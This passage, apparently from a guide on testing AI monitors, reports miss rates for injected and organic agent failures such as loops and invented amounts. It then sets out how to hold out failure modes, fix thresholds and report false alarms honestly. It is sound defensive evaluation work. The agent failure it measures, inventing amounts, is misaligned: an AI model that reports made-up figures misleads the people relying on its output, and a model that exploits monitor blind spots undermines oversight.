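| Mild loops, same generator as in training | 300 | 60 | 24% |
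| Loops from a generator not used in training | 300 | 90 | 35% |
| Invented amounts, a mode not used in training | 300 | 180 | 65% |
| Organic failures reported by suppliers | 11 | 4 | 65% |

The monitor missed 28% of all 1,211 failures, but that figure means little because it depends on how many failures of each kind the developer chose to inject. The separate rows are more informative. The last two have the same upper limit for different reasons. The monitor missed most of the invented amounts. It missed only about a third of the organic failures, but there were too few of them to be sure of the rate.

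Holding out a failure mode or a generator means not using it for any decision about the monitor, including which prompt and threshold to use and when to stop training. Holding out individual examples from the same generator isn't enough. If the developer looks at the results and then changes the monitor, the next test needs a new mode or generator.

The developer should also fix the threshold before the test and report the false-alarm rate on new healthy runs at that threshold. Otherwise, the developer could lower the threshold until the monitor caught the held-out failures, without mentioning how many more healthy runs it flagged. The report should state how many injected failures the developer discarded and why.

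The report should count organic failures separately, because a few of them would barely affect an average that includes a thousand injected ones. It should also include how each organic failure was found and which version of the agent produced it. After the company switches to a new language model, the developer can rerun the injected tests right away but has to start collecting organic failures from zero.
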